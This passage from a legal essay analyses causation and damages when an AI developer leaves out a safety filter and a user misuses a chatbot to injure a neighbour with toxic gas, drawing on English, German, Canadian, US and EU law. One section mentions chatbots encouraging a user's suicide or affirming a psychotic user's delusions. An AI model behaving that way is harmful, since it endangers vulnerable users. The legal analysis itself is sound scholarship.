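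The prosecution would also have to prove the increase itself beyond serious doubt. Suppose the only evidence in case A is a trial that recorded ten injuries in a million uses without the filter and six in a million uses with it. If the filter had no effect, chance alone would put ten or more of the 16 injuries in the unfiltered group about 23 percent of the time, so a court could hardly treat the trial as proof. With ten times as many uses and the same injury rates, there would be 100 injuries without the filter and 60 with it, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

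### A filter that endangers some users

So far the filter has either helped people or made no difference to them. But a filter can also cause accidents by refusing innocent questions, as in the example of the mixed cleaning products. Suppose the figures in case A break down as follows:

| Source of the injury | Injuries per million uses, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | 9 | 3 |
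| Accidents at home | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

A woman mixes the products by accident, gets muddled advice from the unfiltered chatbot and is hurt. If the court compares total risks, the manager is responsible for her injury because leaving out the filter raised the total from six to ten. But leaving it out lowered the risk for people in her position from three to one, so the manager would be guilty of injuring someone whom the breach had made safer.

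The court should therefore compare the risks for people in the victim's position. In another of Hefendehl's examples, which supports this, a rescuer saves a small child from a fire by throwing it into a neighbour's arms, and the child is injured. The emergency may justify the throw, but Hefendehl does not offset the danger of the throw against the danger of the fire when deciding whether to attribute the injury to the rescuer. If a court cannot offset two dangers to the same child at this stage, it has even less reason to offset dangers to different people.

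Total injuries still matter in deciding whether there was a breach. If the filter caused so many accidents that injuries rose overall, reasonable care might not require it, in which case leaving it out would not be a breach. Once the court has found a breach, it should compare the risk of deliberate misuse with and without the filter, because that is the danger the filter was supposed to prevent.

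This approach brings back some of the doubt that Roxin's theory was meant to overcome. Suppose the neighbour breathes in gas from the flat next door, and no log shows whether the user made it deliberately or by accident. That is an ordinary question of fact, so a criminal court has to assume the version that favours the manager. The court therefore assumes an accident, because the missing filter lowered the risk of accidents, and acquits the manager. The more finely a court divides the users, the more often such doubts will arise, and a company that keeps few records will benefit.

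## Civil rules that ease proof: increased risk and shifted burdens

German criminal courts rejected Roxin's view that making a harm more likely can be enough for liability, but civil courts have sometimes accepted something close to it. In a few English cases, judges ordered careless employers to pay for an illness because the employers had raised the risk of it, although nobody could show that care would have prevented it. Other courts presume that a careless person caused the harm unless that person proves otherwise. Under both approaches, claimants sue for the injury itself, so those who win can usually recover the whole loss.

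### The missing shower

The English rule began with *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. McGhee worked in a dusty brick kiln. The employer was not at fault for the dust, but it had carelessly failed to provide showers, so he cycled home caked in dust and sweat. He developed dermatitis. The doctors agreed that brick dust had caused it and that a shower would have reduced the risk. They could not say by how much, or whether he would have avoided the disease without the extra exposure on the ride home.

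The worker in *McGhee* won. Under an earlier case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), an employer was liable if dust it had wrongly exposed a worker to had contributed to his lung disease, even if other dust had contributed too. In *McGhee*, nobody knew whether the extra dust had contributed at all. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), explains that lawyers now understand the *McGhee* judges to have treated a contribution to the risk of disease as if it were a contribution to the disease.

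One of the judges, Lord Salmon, defended the result with invented figures. Suppose 52 percent of workers would get dermatitis even with showers, and 90 percent without. He said that under the ordinary rule the employer would not be liable, because a worker would probably have fallen ill anyway. Yet if the first figure were 48 percent, the employer would be liable even if the lack of showers raised it only to 60, which he thought made no sense.

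His second example contains a mistake. The right figure is the attributable fraction, the share of sick workers who would have stayed well with showers. That share is (90 − 52) / 90, or 42 percent, in the first example and (60 − 48) / 60, or 20 percent, in the second. On those figures alone, the worker would lose in both cases. Lord Salmon's complaint is still fair for figures near the 50 percent threshold. If showers would have cut the risk from 90 percent to 44, the share would be 51 percent and the worker would recover full damages. Lord Phillips conceded that the balance of probabilities test can produce capricious results, but he did not see how that made the test contrary to the common law.

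### One possible cause or five

If *McGhee* had applied to every negligence case, raising a risk would have been enough to prove causation, and almost anyone who left out a useful precaution would have been liable whenever the harm it was meant to prevent occurred. The House of Lords ruled this out in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988).

A baby born three months early went blind from a condition of the retina. Hospital staff had carelessly given him too much oxygen, which can cause the condition, but so can four other problems he had had. The Court of Appeal found for him by applying *McGhee*. The House of Lords disagreed and adopted the reasoning of the dissenting judge, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, who had said that failing to guard against one of five possible causes was "no evidence as to which of those five caused the injury". In *McGhee*, by contrast, brick dust was known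 to have caused the harm.

### Asbestos and several employers

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords reconsidered *McGhee*. The victims had developed mesothelioma after working for several employers, each of which had wrongly exposed them to asbestos. This fatal cancer is almost always caused by asbestos, and breathing in more fibres does not make it worse once it has begun. Scientists could not identify which employer's fibres had started it. Under the but-for test, each employer could blame the others, so every victim would lose.

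The judges held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer that had not caused the disease, but thought leaving the victim with nothing would be more unjust. He confined his reasoning to cases where one could effectively rule out any cause except asbestos at work. Lord Rodger's conditions were somewhat looser. Claimants must have proved all they possibly could, the remaining doubt must come from the limits of science, and the breach must have raised the risk to the claimant personally, not just to people in general.

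*Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned a man who had also breathed in asbestos while self-employed. The House of Lords held that the exception still applied, but most of the judges limited what each employer had to pay. Lord Hoffmann treated the risk as the damage, so an employer responsible for a third of the risk would pay a third of the compensation. He also required the competing causes to work in the same way, so a claimant whose lung cancer might be due to asbestos or to smoking could not use the exception.

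Many of the old employers were insolvent, so victims stood to lose much of their compensation. Parliament intervened within months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, every employer liable for a victim's mesothelioma is liable for all of the damage, so the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them. The section applies only to mesothelioma.

*Sienkiewicz* shows how far the combined rules can reach. Enid Costello worked in the office of a factory that made steel drums, where she breathed in a little asbestos on top of what everyone breathes in from the general air. The trial judge estimated that the factory had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of 18 percent. The attributable fraction is 4.39 / 28.39, or about 15 percent. The judge dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. The Supreme Court unanimously held the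 employer liable, and section 3 made the employer pay for the whole loss. In a second appeal that the court heard with hers, the family of a woman who had breathed in asbestos at her secondary school kept an award of £240,000, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz (Administratrix of the Estate of Enid Costello) v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011).

Lord Phillips explained that courts did not calculate the probability of causation because the figures were not good enough. If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, each employer's share of the exposure should be the probability that it caused the disease. But researchers had to reconstruct exposures from decades earlier, and they had little data on people who, like Mrs Costello, had breathed in very small amounts. Scientists had also given up the theory that a single fibre starts the disease, so early and late exposures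 might work together. He wrote that the courts could go back to the ordinary test if scientists came to understand the disease better.

He added that even perfect figures would not always justify using the ordinary test. If four careless employers had each supplied a quarter of the asbestos, any given employer would probably not have caused the disease, but at least one of them certainly would have. It would be unfair to leave the victim without compensation.

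### The Canadian and Californian limits

Canada's version of the exception is narrower. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012) concerned a man riding a motorcycle in wet weather with his wife behind him. The bike was about 100 pounds overloaded and he was speeding. A nail fell out of the rear tyre, which deflated, and the bike crashed, leaving her with a brain injury. She could not show scientifically that a lawful speed and weight would have prevented the crash, so the trial judge relied on the increased risk instead.

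According to the headnote in vLex's *Clements v. Clements*, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had made two errors. He required a scientific reconstruction to prove but-for causation, although a judge may infer it from ordinary evidence using common sense. He also applied the increased-risk test, which is available only if the loss would not have happened but for the negligence of two or more people and the claimant cannot prove which of them caused it. The court expected such cases to be rare, according to Slaw's *SCC Clarifies but for Impossibility in Clements v. Clements*.

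The court left open one situation that matters for AI. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Causation Principles in Negligence Cases* describes it as a mass claim over a toxic substance, where statistics prove that the defendant injured some members of a group but nobody can tell which ones. The ten victims in case A would be in this position if they sued together, because the missing filter injured at least four of them.

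In *Rutherford v Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's Supreme Court relaxed the rule for cancers due to asbestos. The claimant must prove exposure to the defendant's product, and that this exposure was a substantial factor in the total dose and therefore in the risk of cancer, but does not have to trace the cancer to particular fibres. The court refused to make manufacturers disprove causation, because it thought claimants could manage under the relaxed test.

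### Does a missing filter fit the exception?

The Canadian exception does not seem to fit a chatbot injury, even though both the developer and the user are wrongdoers. Nobody doubts that the user caused the neighbour's injury, so the only doubt is about the developer, as it was about the husband in *Clements*.

A case with two careless developers would come closer. Suppose the user consulted two unfiltered chatbots and nobody can tell which of them supplied the recipe. Each company could blame the other, as the asbestos employers did. The exception would resolve the doubt about which company was responsible, but the neighbour would still have to show that filters on both chatbots would have prevented the injury. In case A, that chance is only 40 percent on the figures alone.

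*McGhee* is the better comparison. McGhee's employer lawfully exposed him to brick dust during his shift, but unlawfully left him covered in it afterwards. Similarly, a careful developer would still have supplied the recipe to users who can get past a filter, while only a careless one would have supplied it to the rest. The same recipe produced the same gas whichever group the attacker belonged to. A textbook might also satisfy Lord Hoffmann's condition that the causes must work in the same way, because a printed recipe is as useful to an attacker as one from a chatbot.

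Even so, an English court would probably refuse to extend the exception. The doubt about mesothelioma came from the limits of science, whereas the doubt about the filter concerns what one person would have done after a refusal, which is a kind of doubt courts regularly face, as in *Allied Maples*. Lord Phillips also saw no objection in principle to using statistics where the possible causes are alternatives rather than working together. A developer can measure how often a filter works far more easily than anyone can measure a worker's exposure to asbestos 40 years ago. Judges created the exception because they had no good figures, so the case for extending it weakens as the figures on filters improve.

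The claim would also fail if a log showed that the attacker was one of the persistent users whom no filter stops, because Lord Rodger required a risk to the claimant personally.

### The missing witness

A presumption keeps the but-for test and changes only how the parties prove or disprove causation. In its weaker form, the judge allows the jury to infer causation from the breach. In its stronger form, the defendant must prove that the breach made no difference, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

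The Supreme Court of California used the stronger form in *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A man and his five-year-old son drowned in a hotel pool, and nobody saw it happen. State law required the hotel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and it did neither. A lifeguard might have saved them and would at least have seen how they got into difficulty, so the hotel's breach had left the family without a witness. The court therefore made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. Ramakrishnan notes that the judges also relied on how much more blameworthy the hotel was.

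The hotel argued that it could have obeyed the law by putting up a sign, and that a sign would not have saved anyone. The court refused to compare the hotel's conduct with this cheaper alternative, because doing so would treat a hotel that did nothing as if the law had never called for a lifeguard. The neighbour could use the ruling to argue that the comparison should not assume the most basic filter, but only where a specific rule makes the better precaution the main requirement.

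*Haft* fits some missing safety practices better than others. Monitoring resembles a lifeguard because it can both interrupt an attack and record it. If the company carelessly failed to monitor its users and so has no log of the attacker's requests, it should have to prove that monitoring would not have helped. If the company lacked a filter but kept complete logs, the neighbour can find out what the attacker asked and how many times, so there is no missing evidence to justify shifting the burden of proof.

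### From carelessness to cause

The weaker form is associated with *Zuchowicz v United States*, a 1998 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Doctors at a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her family had to show that the overdose was responsible, not just the drug itself, which might have harmed her even at the proper dose. A claimant against a chatbot's developer faces the same problem in showing that the missing filter was responsible, not just the chatbot itself.

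Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that an act is often negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident. If that kind of accident then happens, he held, this is "enough to support a finding" that the negligence caused it, and the negligent party can produce evidence that it did not. Ramakrishnan considers this rule especially favourable to claimants but finds milder versions throughout American negligence law. For example, many courts presume that people would have followed a warning they never received. That presumption could help a claimant who says that a developer failed to warn about a dangerous feature, whereas the buyer in *Allied Maples* had to prove that it would have acted on its solicitors' advice.

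Calabresi's inference is sensible when a court knows only that the precaution normally works. But it ignores how much the negligent act raised the risk, which could be by a third or by a factor of a hundred. Leaving out the filter was careless in both case A and case C, and the accident was of the expected kind in both, yet the inference is right 99 times in 100 in case C and only 40 times in 100 in case A. When a court has reliable figures on how well the precaution works, it should prefer them to the inference.

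### Gross errors in German hospitals

Section 630h(5) of the German Civil Code helps patients prove causation when a doctor makes a gross error, meaning one that a competent doctor should never make. If errors of that kind can cause the patient's injury, the court presumes that this one did. The doctor must then prove that the error did not cause the injury, or that a causal link was extremely unlikely.

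The same provision covers tests that a doctor carelessly failed to carry out. The presumption applies if the test would probably have produced a finding that called for treatment, and if ignoring that finding would have been a gross error. The patient does not have to prove that the doctor would have acted on the result or that treatment would have worked.

The German rule would reverse the earlier result on the missing evaluation. The neighbour lost because the three steps together had only about a 45 percent chance of preventing the injury. Under the rule, the 80 percent chance that the evaluation would have found the fault would be enough, provided that releasing the chatbot after finding it would have been a gross error. The court would then presume the other two steps in the neighbour's favour.

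Section 630h covers only medical treatment, but the courts developed its rule about gross errors before the legislature wrote it down, and they have applied it to other occupations. In 2017 the BGH extended it to lifeguards who were slow to rescue a girl caught in the rope of a buoy, because a lifeguard's job, like a doctor's, is to protect life and health. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot does not have that job, so the argument for extending the rule would be stronger against a company that offers a chatbot for people in a mental health crisis.

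### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, eases proof for a much larger group of claimants. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The claimant must prove the damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

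Article 10 then provides presumptions. A court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

None of these establishes causation, but two further presumptions can. The first applies if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". The second applies if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The second presumption can also establish the defect.

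The recitals to the European Union's directive, which explain its purpose, give machine learning as an example of complexity. A claimant who says that proof is too difficult does not have to explain how the AI system works. According to the recitals, the usual standard of proof, which in many countries requires a high degree of probability, would make the right to compensation ineffective in such cases, but the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof altogether. National courts already had some freedom to ease the claimant's burden. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that these courts could presume a defect and a causal link in vaccine claims, even without a scientific consensus.

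The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive does not list what evidence is enough, but a log showing that the attacker was persistent would be good evidence, and so would a test showing that the missing filter would have let the same requests through. The company can also contest the claim that proof is excessively difficult. Separately, it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, though member states can limit this defence.

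The malfunction presumption is unlikely to apply in the neighbour's case, because the recitals limit foreseeable use to lawful and readily predictable behaviour, and making toxic gas to hurt someone is not lawful. Under Article 13, however, the attacker's crime would not reduce the company's liability for a defective product. The recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a weakness in a product's security.

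Whether a court presumes causation may depend on how it describes the defect. If the defect is that the chatbot explains how to make toxic gas, an injury from the gas is typical of it. If the defect is the missing filter, only four of the ten injuries in case A result from it, so such injuries are not typically due to the defect. The second description is more accurate, because no filter blocks every request and people are not entitled to expect perfection. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the neighbour in case B could not prove a defect just by showing that a competitor used the better filter.

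### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. If a claimant had proved that a developer breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, a court would usually have presumed that the breach influenced the AI's output, provided that such influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

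In the neighbour's case, the presumption would have covered whether a filter would have blocked the recipe, but not whether the user would then have found it elsewhere.

### When the AI itself misbehaves

Ramakrishnan proposes a different kind of help for American claimants, a malfunction doctrine for negligence. Under this doctrine, if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, or agreed with a psychotic user's delusion that a relative was plotting murder, the claimant's case could go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then decide for either side. A court might recognise a malfunction when the model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety. The doctrine is based on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which some accidents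 are evidence of carelessness because they rarely happen without it.

The doctrine eases proof of breach, and Ramakrishnan offers it on the assumption that the claimant can establish causation. But it might help indirectly with part of that task. Inferring that a careful developer's chatbot would not have encouraged suicide already means inferring that the carelessness led to the encouragement. The user might still have died without that encouragement, and OpenAI has raised this kind of doubt in one lawsuit by alleging that a teenager who killed himself was already mentally ill.

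The doctrine can also affect causation indirectly. American juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, and Ramakrishnan observes that judges tend to be lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. But the doctrine would not help much with the missing filter, because a chatbot that answers a question about making gas may have done what its user wanted, and the neighbour can prove the breach anyway. The doctrine is useful mainly when nobody outside the company knows which precaution it left out.

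### The three cases under relaxed rules

The table shows how the neighbour's civil claim would end if the injury figures were the only evidence of causation. It assumes that a court would apply each rule to an AI developer, a question no court has yet decided.

| Case | Share prevented | Ordinary rule, England or US | Ordinary rule, Germany | Increased risk is enough | Reversed burden, England or US | Reversed burden, Germany |
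|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Loses | Loses | Wins | Depends on harm from the filter | Wins |
| B | 70% | Wins | Probably loses | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| C | 99% | Wins | Probably wins | Wins | Wins | Wins |

The English result in case B is less certain than it looks. Lord Phillips called a risk ratio just over 2 a tenuous basis for finding causation, partly because studies can be unreliable. The ratio in case B is higher, at 3.33, but an English judge would still want to know how the company or the neighbour's experts had measured it.

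In case A, reversing the burden in England or the United States may achieve surprisingly little. The company has to show that the filter would probably not have saved the neighbour, and it can argue that there would still have been six injuries instead of ten. But if the filter would itself have caused one of those six, by refusing an innocent question, it would have saved five of the original ten, and the evidence is evenly balanced. So the company wins only if it can also show that the filter would have caused less than one injury per million uses. The reversed burden shifts the risk of that gap in the statistics from the neighbour to the company.

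Reversing the burden of proof has a much greater effect in Germany because the standard of proof is higher. Normally, the neighbour would have to leave the judge with no serious doubt that the filter would have worked. After the reversal, the company has to prove to the same standard that the filter would have failed, which it can't do if the filter had a 40 percent chance of working.

The EU presumptions probably fall in between. A German court could well find a causal link "likely" in case B, where the claim would probably fail under the ordinary rule. Case A is uncertain because the directive does not define "likely", and a court could reasonably refuse to call a 40 percent chance likely.

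### Full damages for a 40 percent chance

Suppose each of the ten victims in case A lost £100,000. The missing filter caused four of the injuries, a loss of £400,000. Under the ordinary English rule, the company pays nothing. If increasing the risk is enough, it pays £1 million, including £600,000 for injuries that the filter would not have prevented. An American case that Ramakrishnan cites, *Gardner v National Bulk Carriers* (1962), went even further. A ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The appeals court held the shipping company liable for full damages, though a search might well have been useless.

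This is a strong objection where the figures are reliable. In case A, the ordinary rule wrongly turns away four people, while the relaxed rule wrongly pays six. In case B, an English court does not need a relaxed rule, because the neighbour wins anyway. So when the figures are good and the standard is more likely than not, easing proof changes the outcome mainly in cases where it causes more mistakes than it corrects. Germany's ordinary rule, by contrast, would probably turn away all ten victims in case B, seven of them wrongly, while reversing the burden would wrongly pay only three. A presumption can therefore correct more mistakes where civil claimants must prove their case to near certainty.

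Lord Bingham would reply that wrongly turning away an innocent victim is worse than wrongly charging a careless defendant. On the figures for case A, that justifies the relaxed rule only if the first mistake is more than one and a half times as bad as the second. For Mrs Costello's employer, it would have to be more than five times as bad. Lord Bingham was also considering victims whom some careless employer had certainly harmed. In case A, six of the ten victims would have been injured even if every developer had been careful, and the only wrongdoing that made a difference to them was their attackers'.

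The objection is much weaker when the company is the reason nobody has reliable figures. If it kept no logs and deleted the model, nobody can know whether the right figure is 40 percent or 90 percent, and the company should not benefit from that doubt. This principle underlies *Haft* and supports a presumption that the company can rebut by producing the evidence. If the evidence shows that the figure is 40 percent, there is little justification for full damages.

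Under *Barker*, a company that increased the risk can be held liable for only part of the damage, and this rule still applies outside mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied it to the case of a man who died of lung cancer after working with asbestos for several employers. The six that his family sued were responsible for about 35 percent of his exposure, so they paid about 35 percent of the damages. If an English court extended the exception to AI developers, it would probably divide damages the same way, and the neighbour in case A would receive £40,000.

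## Loss of chance: paying for the lost probability

The neighbour in case A might also receive £40,000 under the loss of chance doctrine. A court applying it estimates the probability that careful conduct would have led to a better outcome, and awards that share of the damages. Unlike *Barker*, the doctrine does not depend on a gap in scientific knowledge about what caused the harm. It developed mainly in patients' claims over late diagnosis, and courts disagree about whether to accept it even in those claims.

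### Lost prizes and lost cures

According to Pressman's *Probabilistic Tort Law* (2026), lawyers generally trace the common-law doctrine to *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). The organiser of a beauty contest failed to tell a semi-finalist about the final selection in time for her to attend. Nobody could know whether she would have been one of the twelve winners, but she recovered damages for losing the chance. She sued for breach of contract, and the organiser had promised her that chance.

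English courts have refused to treat a patient's chance of recovery in the same way. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy fell from a rope and injured his hip. The hospital missed the injury for five days, and he developed a permanent disability. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25 percent chance of avoiding it, and awarded him £11,500, a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords reversed the award. When the boy arrived at the hospital, either enough blood vessels in his hip had survived the fall for treatment to work, or too few had. It was 75 percent likely that too few had, so the court treated that as fact and held that the fall had caused the disability.

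On this reasoning, the boy's hip was either treatable or not, and nobody knew which, so he did not really have a 25 percent chance. One could say the same of the user who made the gas, who was either someone who gives up after a refusal or someone who persists.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 percent. Gregg lost in the House of Lords by three to two. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it irrational to compensate patients for losing good prospects but not for losing poor ones. Baroness Hale, in the majority, worried that compensating for lost chances would also work against patients, because those who now receive full damages might receive only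 a proportion.

French courts compensate lost chances, including in medical cases, under the doctrine of *perte de chance*. The claimant must show that a favourable possibility has certainly disappeared, and the award must be less than the full value of the outcome. The doctrine also applies when the lost chance was above 50 percent, so a patient who lost a 70 percent chance of recovery would typically receive 70 percent of the damages, whereas an English court would award the full amount.

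Quebec's civil law has French roots, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused to apply the doctrine to medical negligence there in *Laferrière v Lawson* (1991). A doctor removed a lump from a woman's breast without telling her it was cancerous. She found out four years later and died of cancer three years after that. Justice Gonthier distinguished her case from a lost lottery ticket, which is worth something only because it might win. Her illness had already run its course, so a court could investigate what had caused her death and decide on the balance of probabilities. Her estate recovered damages for her distress and the poorer quality of her remaining life, but not for her lost chance of survival.

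### Partial damages in American courts

American courts are divided. A 2015 survey that Pressman cites found that 24 states had adopted some version of the doctrine and 17 had rejected it. Maryland's highest court reaffirmed its rejection in 2022.

In *Herskovits*, one of the most influential cases, a late cancer diagnosis cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. According to the lead opinion, doctors would otherwise escape liability for any patient with less than an even chance of survival, however flagrant their negligence. Under a concurring opinion that later courts have widely followed, the award would have been 14 percent of full damages, because the patient's chance had fallen by 14 percentage points.

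*Matsuyama v Birnbaum*, a Massachusetts case from 2008, shows how a jury can do the calculation. A doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer, and the man died. The jury found that he would have had a 37.5 percent chance of survival with proper care, and that the doctor's negligence had reduced it to between zero and 5 percent. It valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5 percent of that, or $328,125. This award treats the remaining chance as zero. If it was 5 percent, the loss was 32.5 percentage points, worth $284,375.

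The jury also awarded $160,000 for pain and suffering. The court said that a doctor must pay in full for any pain that the negligence itself caused, but only in proportion for the pain of dying, which the patient would probably have suffered anyway.

### Is the lost chance the injury?

Courts explain partial damages in two ways. On the injury view, the injury is the lost chance of survival. The doctor in *Herskovits* certainly reduced the patient's chance, so the family can prove causation by the usual standard. On the partial-proof view, the injury is the death. The family cannot show that the doctor probably caused it, but the court makes an exception to that standard and awards damages in proportion to the probability that he did. Pressman describes the difference as "caused loss of chance" versus "chance of caused loss".

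The choice matters when the harm has not yet happened. On the injury view, a patient can sue as soon as the doctor has reduced the chance of a cure, even if the cancer never returns. The partial-proof view requires a physical harm whose cause a court can investigate, and there is none yet.

Damages can depend on whether the patient has died by the time of trial. In the Louisiana case *Claudet v. Weyrich* (1995), a late diagnosis had raised a patient's risk of dying of cancer from 25 to 58 percent, but the patient was still alive at trial. The appeals court upheld an award that included 33 percent for the risk of death. Simons (2023) points out in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (*DePaul Law Review*, 2024) that if the patient had already died, the family could have recovered full damages. The delay accounted for 33 of the 58 percentage points of risk, so it would probably have been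 the cause of death.

Few American courts have decided whether patients can claim before the harm happens, and most of those have said no. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with the injury view, which most courts that award partial damages seem to accept. Gregg was also still alive when the House of Lords rejected his claim, and the estimates of his prospects had changed over time. Simons says this influenced the decision.

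The two views also differ on claims where the chance exceeds 50 percent. If the injury is the loss of a chance, a patient who loses a 70 percent chance of survival has lost 70 percent of the value of surviving. But American courts almost always award full damages in such cases, because the patient would probably have lived. The partial-proof view explains this more easily, since on that view partial damages are an exception for people who would otherwise receive nothing. Even so, it is odd that a patient recovers 49 percent of the damages for losing a 49 percent chance but all of them for losing a 51 percent chance.

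### Fourteen percent or nineteen?

The concurring judges in *Herskovits* used what Simons calls the subtraction method. The patient's risk of dying rose from 61 to 75 percent, so they awarded the difference, 14 percent. Simons prefers the ratio method, which uses the attributable fraction:

(0.75 − 0.61) / 0.75 = 0.187, or about 19 percent

The 25 in 100 patients who survive a late diagnosis drop out of the calculation because this patient died.

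Simons uses another example to show how much subtraction can undercompensate. A doctor carelessly misdiagnoses 100 patients, which raises their risk of death from 30 to 45 percent. Thirty die who would have died anyway, 15 die because of the mistake and 55 survive. If the loss from each death is $1 million, the doctor has caused $15 million of harm. Under subtraction, each of the 45 bereaved families receives $150,000, for a total of $6.75 million. Under the ratio method, each family receives a third of $1 million, for a total of $15 million.

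Damages under the subtraction method would also total $15 million if the 55 survivors received $150,000 each. But $8.25 million of that would go to people who did not die, and the bereaved families would still get less than half of what the ratio method would give them.

Almost every court that calculates partial damages uses subtraction. Simons suspects this is an accident of history. Courts relied on a 1981 article by Joseph King, whose main example was a heart attack patient who died after a misdiagnosis. With proper care, the patient would have had a 40 percent chance of survival. The mistake raised the risk of death from 60 to 100 percent, so both methods give 40 percent. They differ only if the patient still had some chance of survival after the mistake. Simons found no court that had explicitly compared the two methods.

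The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, uses subtraction in its recent drafts because the method fits the injury view most courts have adopted. That is a good reason to use it while a patient is alive and may recover. Once the patient has died, however, subtraction reduces the family's award because of outcomes that did not happen.

### Forty pence or £40,000

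The choice of method has only a modest effect in *Herskovits* because the patient was already likely to die. For rare harms, it decides whether the award is trivial or large. In case A, the missing filter raises the risk from six to ten injuries per million uses. If the neighbour's loss is £100,000, subtraction gives:

£100,000 × 4 / 1,000,000 = £0.40

The ratio method gives:

£100,000 × 4 / 10 = £40,000

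The ten victims would receive a total of £4 under subtraction and £400,000 under the ratio method. The ratio method's total equals the harm done by the missing filter, which caused four of the ten injuries.

A defender of the injury view could answer that everyone exposed to the risk has a claim, and that a million claims for 40 pence each would also come to £400,000. But hardly anyone would go to court for 40 pence, and almost all the money would go to people who were never hurt.

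The result of the subtraction also depends on when a court starts measuring the risk. Suppose 20 in every million uses involve a request for the gas recipe and, without the filter, half of these would lead to an injury. The court could measure the risk across all uses, across only these 20 requests, or across only the ten users who would injure someone if the chatbot gave them the recipe. The table assumes that the filter itself causes no injuries.

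| Uses the court counts | Risk without the filter | Risk with the filter | Award by subtraction | Award by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0006% | £0.40 | £40,000 |
| The 20 requests for the recipe | 50% | 30% | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| The 10 users who would use it to injure someone | 100% | 60% | £40,000 | £40,000 |

The ratio is the same in every row because harmless uses do not affect it. This makes it a better measure for AI harms than subtraction, under which a company could reduce the award to pence by insisting that the court count every harmless conversation.

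Simons accepts that the ratio method can produce a substantial award even when the risk is small. If carelessness raises a risk from 3 to 4 percent and the harm occurs, the claimant would receive a quarter of the damages. But he warns that statistics about very small risks may be unreliable, in which case a court could refuse to award anything. In case A, the neighbour's award would fall from £40,000 to £20,000 if the filter would have left eight injuries per million uses instead of six.

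### Simons's reasons for paying part of the loss

Simons supports partial damages in medical cases, partly because the ordinary rule can leave doctors with what he calls a pocket of immunity. A doctor who treats patients with a 30 percent chance of survival knows that their families will almost never be able to prove causation, however careless the treatment. By contrast, a boat owner who fails to carry lifesaving equipment cannot count on escaping liability, because the owner cannot know in advance whether someone who falls overboard will drown at once or stay afloat long enough for the equipment to help.

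Another reason for partial damages is that they make the doctor pay for roughly the harm the negligence caused. Maryland's highest court objected, correctly, in *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital Center* (1990) that they also give every individual the wrong amount. In case A, the ordinary rule gives each of the four people whom the filter would have saved £100,000 too little, an error of £400,000 in all. Partial damages give each of those four £60,000 too little and each of the other six £40,000 too much, so the errors add up to £480,000.

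Partial damages therefore cannot be justified by saying that they get more money to the people the company harmed. But they ensure that no victim bears the whole of a loss the company caused and that the company pays the right total. Simons thinks this is the best a court can do when it cannot tell the victims apart. If evidence shows which group a patient belonged to, he would award full damages or nothing.

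Simons also accepts that a chance of survival is valuable to a patient. A Missouri court compared a cancer patient to someone facing three unmarked doors, with death behind two and life behind the third, who would pay to be allowed to choose one. Simons is less persuaded by the argument that the doctor's negligence made causation impossible to prove, because the patient's disease is often just as responsible for the doubt.

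None of these reasons requires a court to call the lost chance an injury, and Simons thinks doing so is a mistake. If losing a chance were an injury, everyone a speeding driver endangered could claim compensation, even if the driver hit nobody. Courts avoid this result by requiring the patient to have suffered the physical harm, but this requirement makes little sense if the injury is the lost chance.

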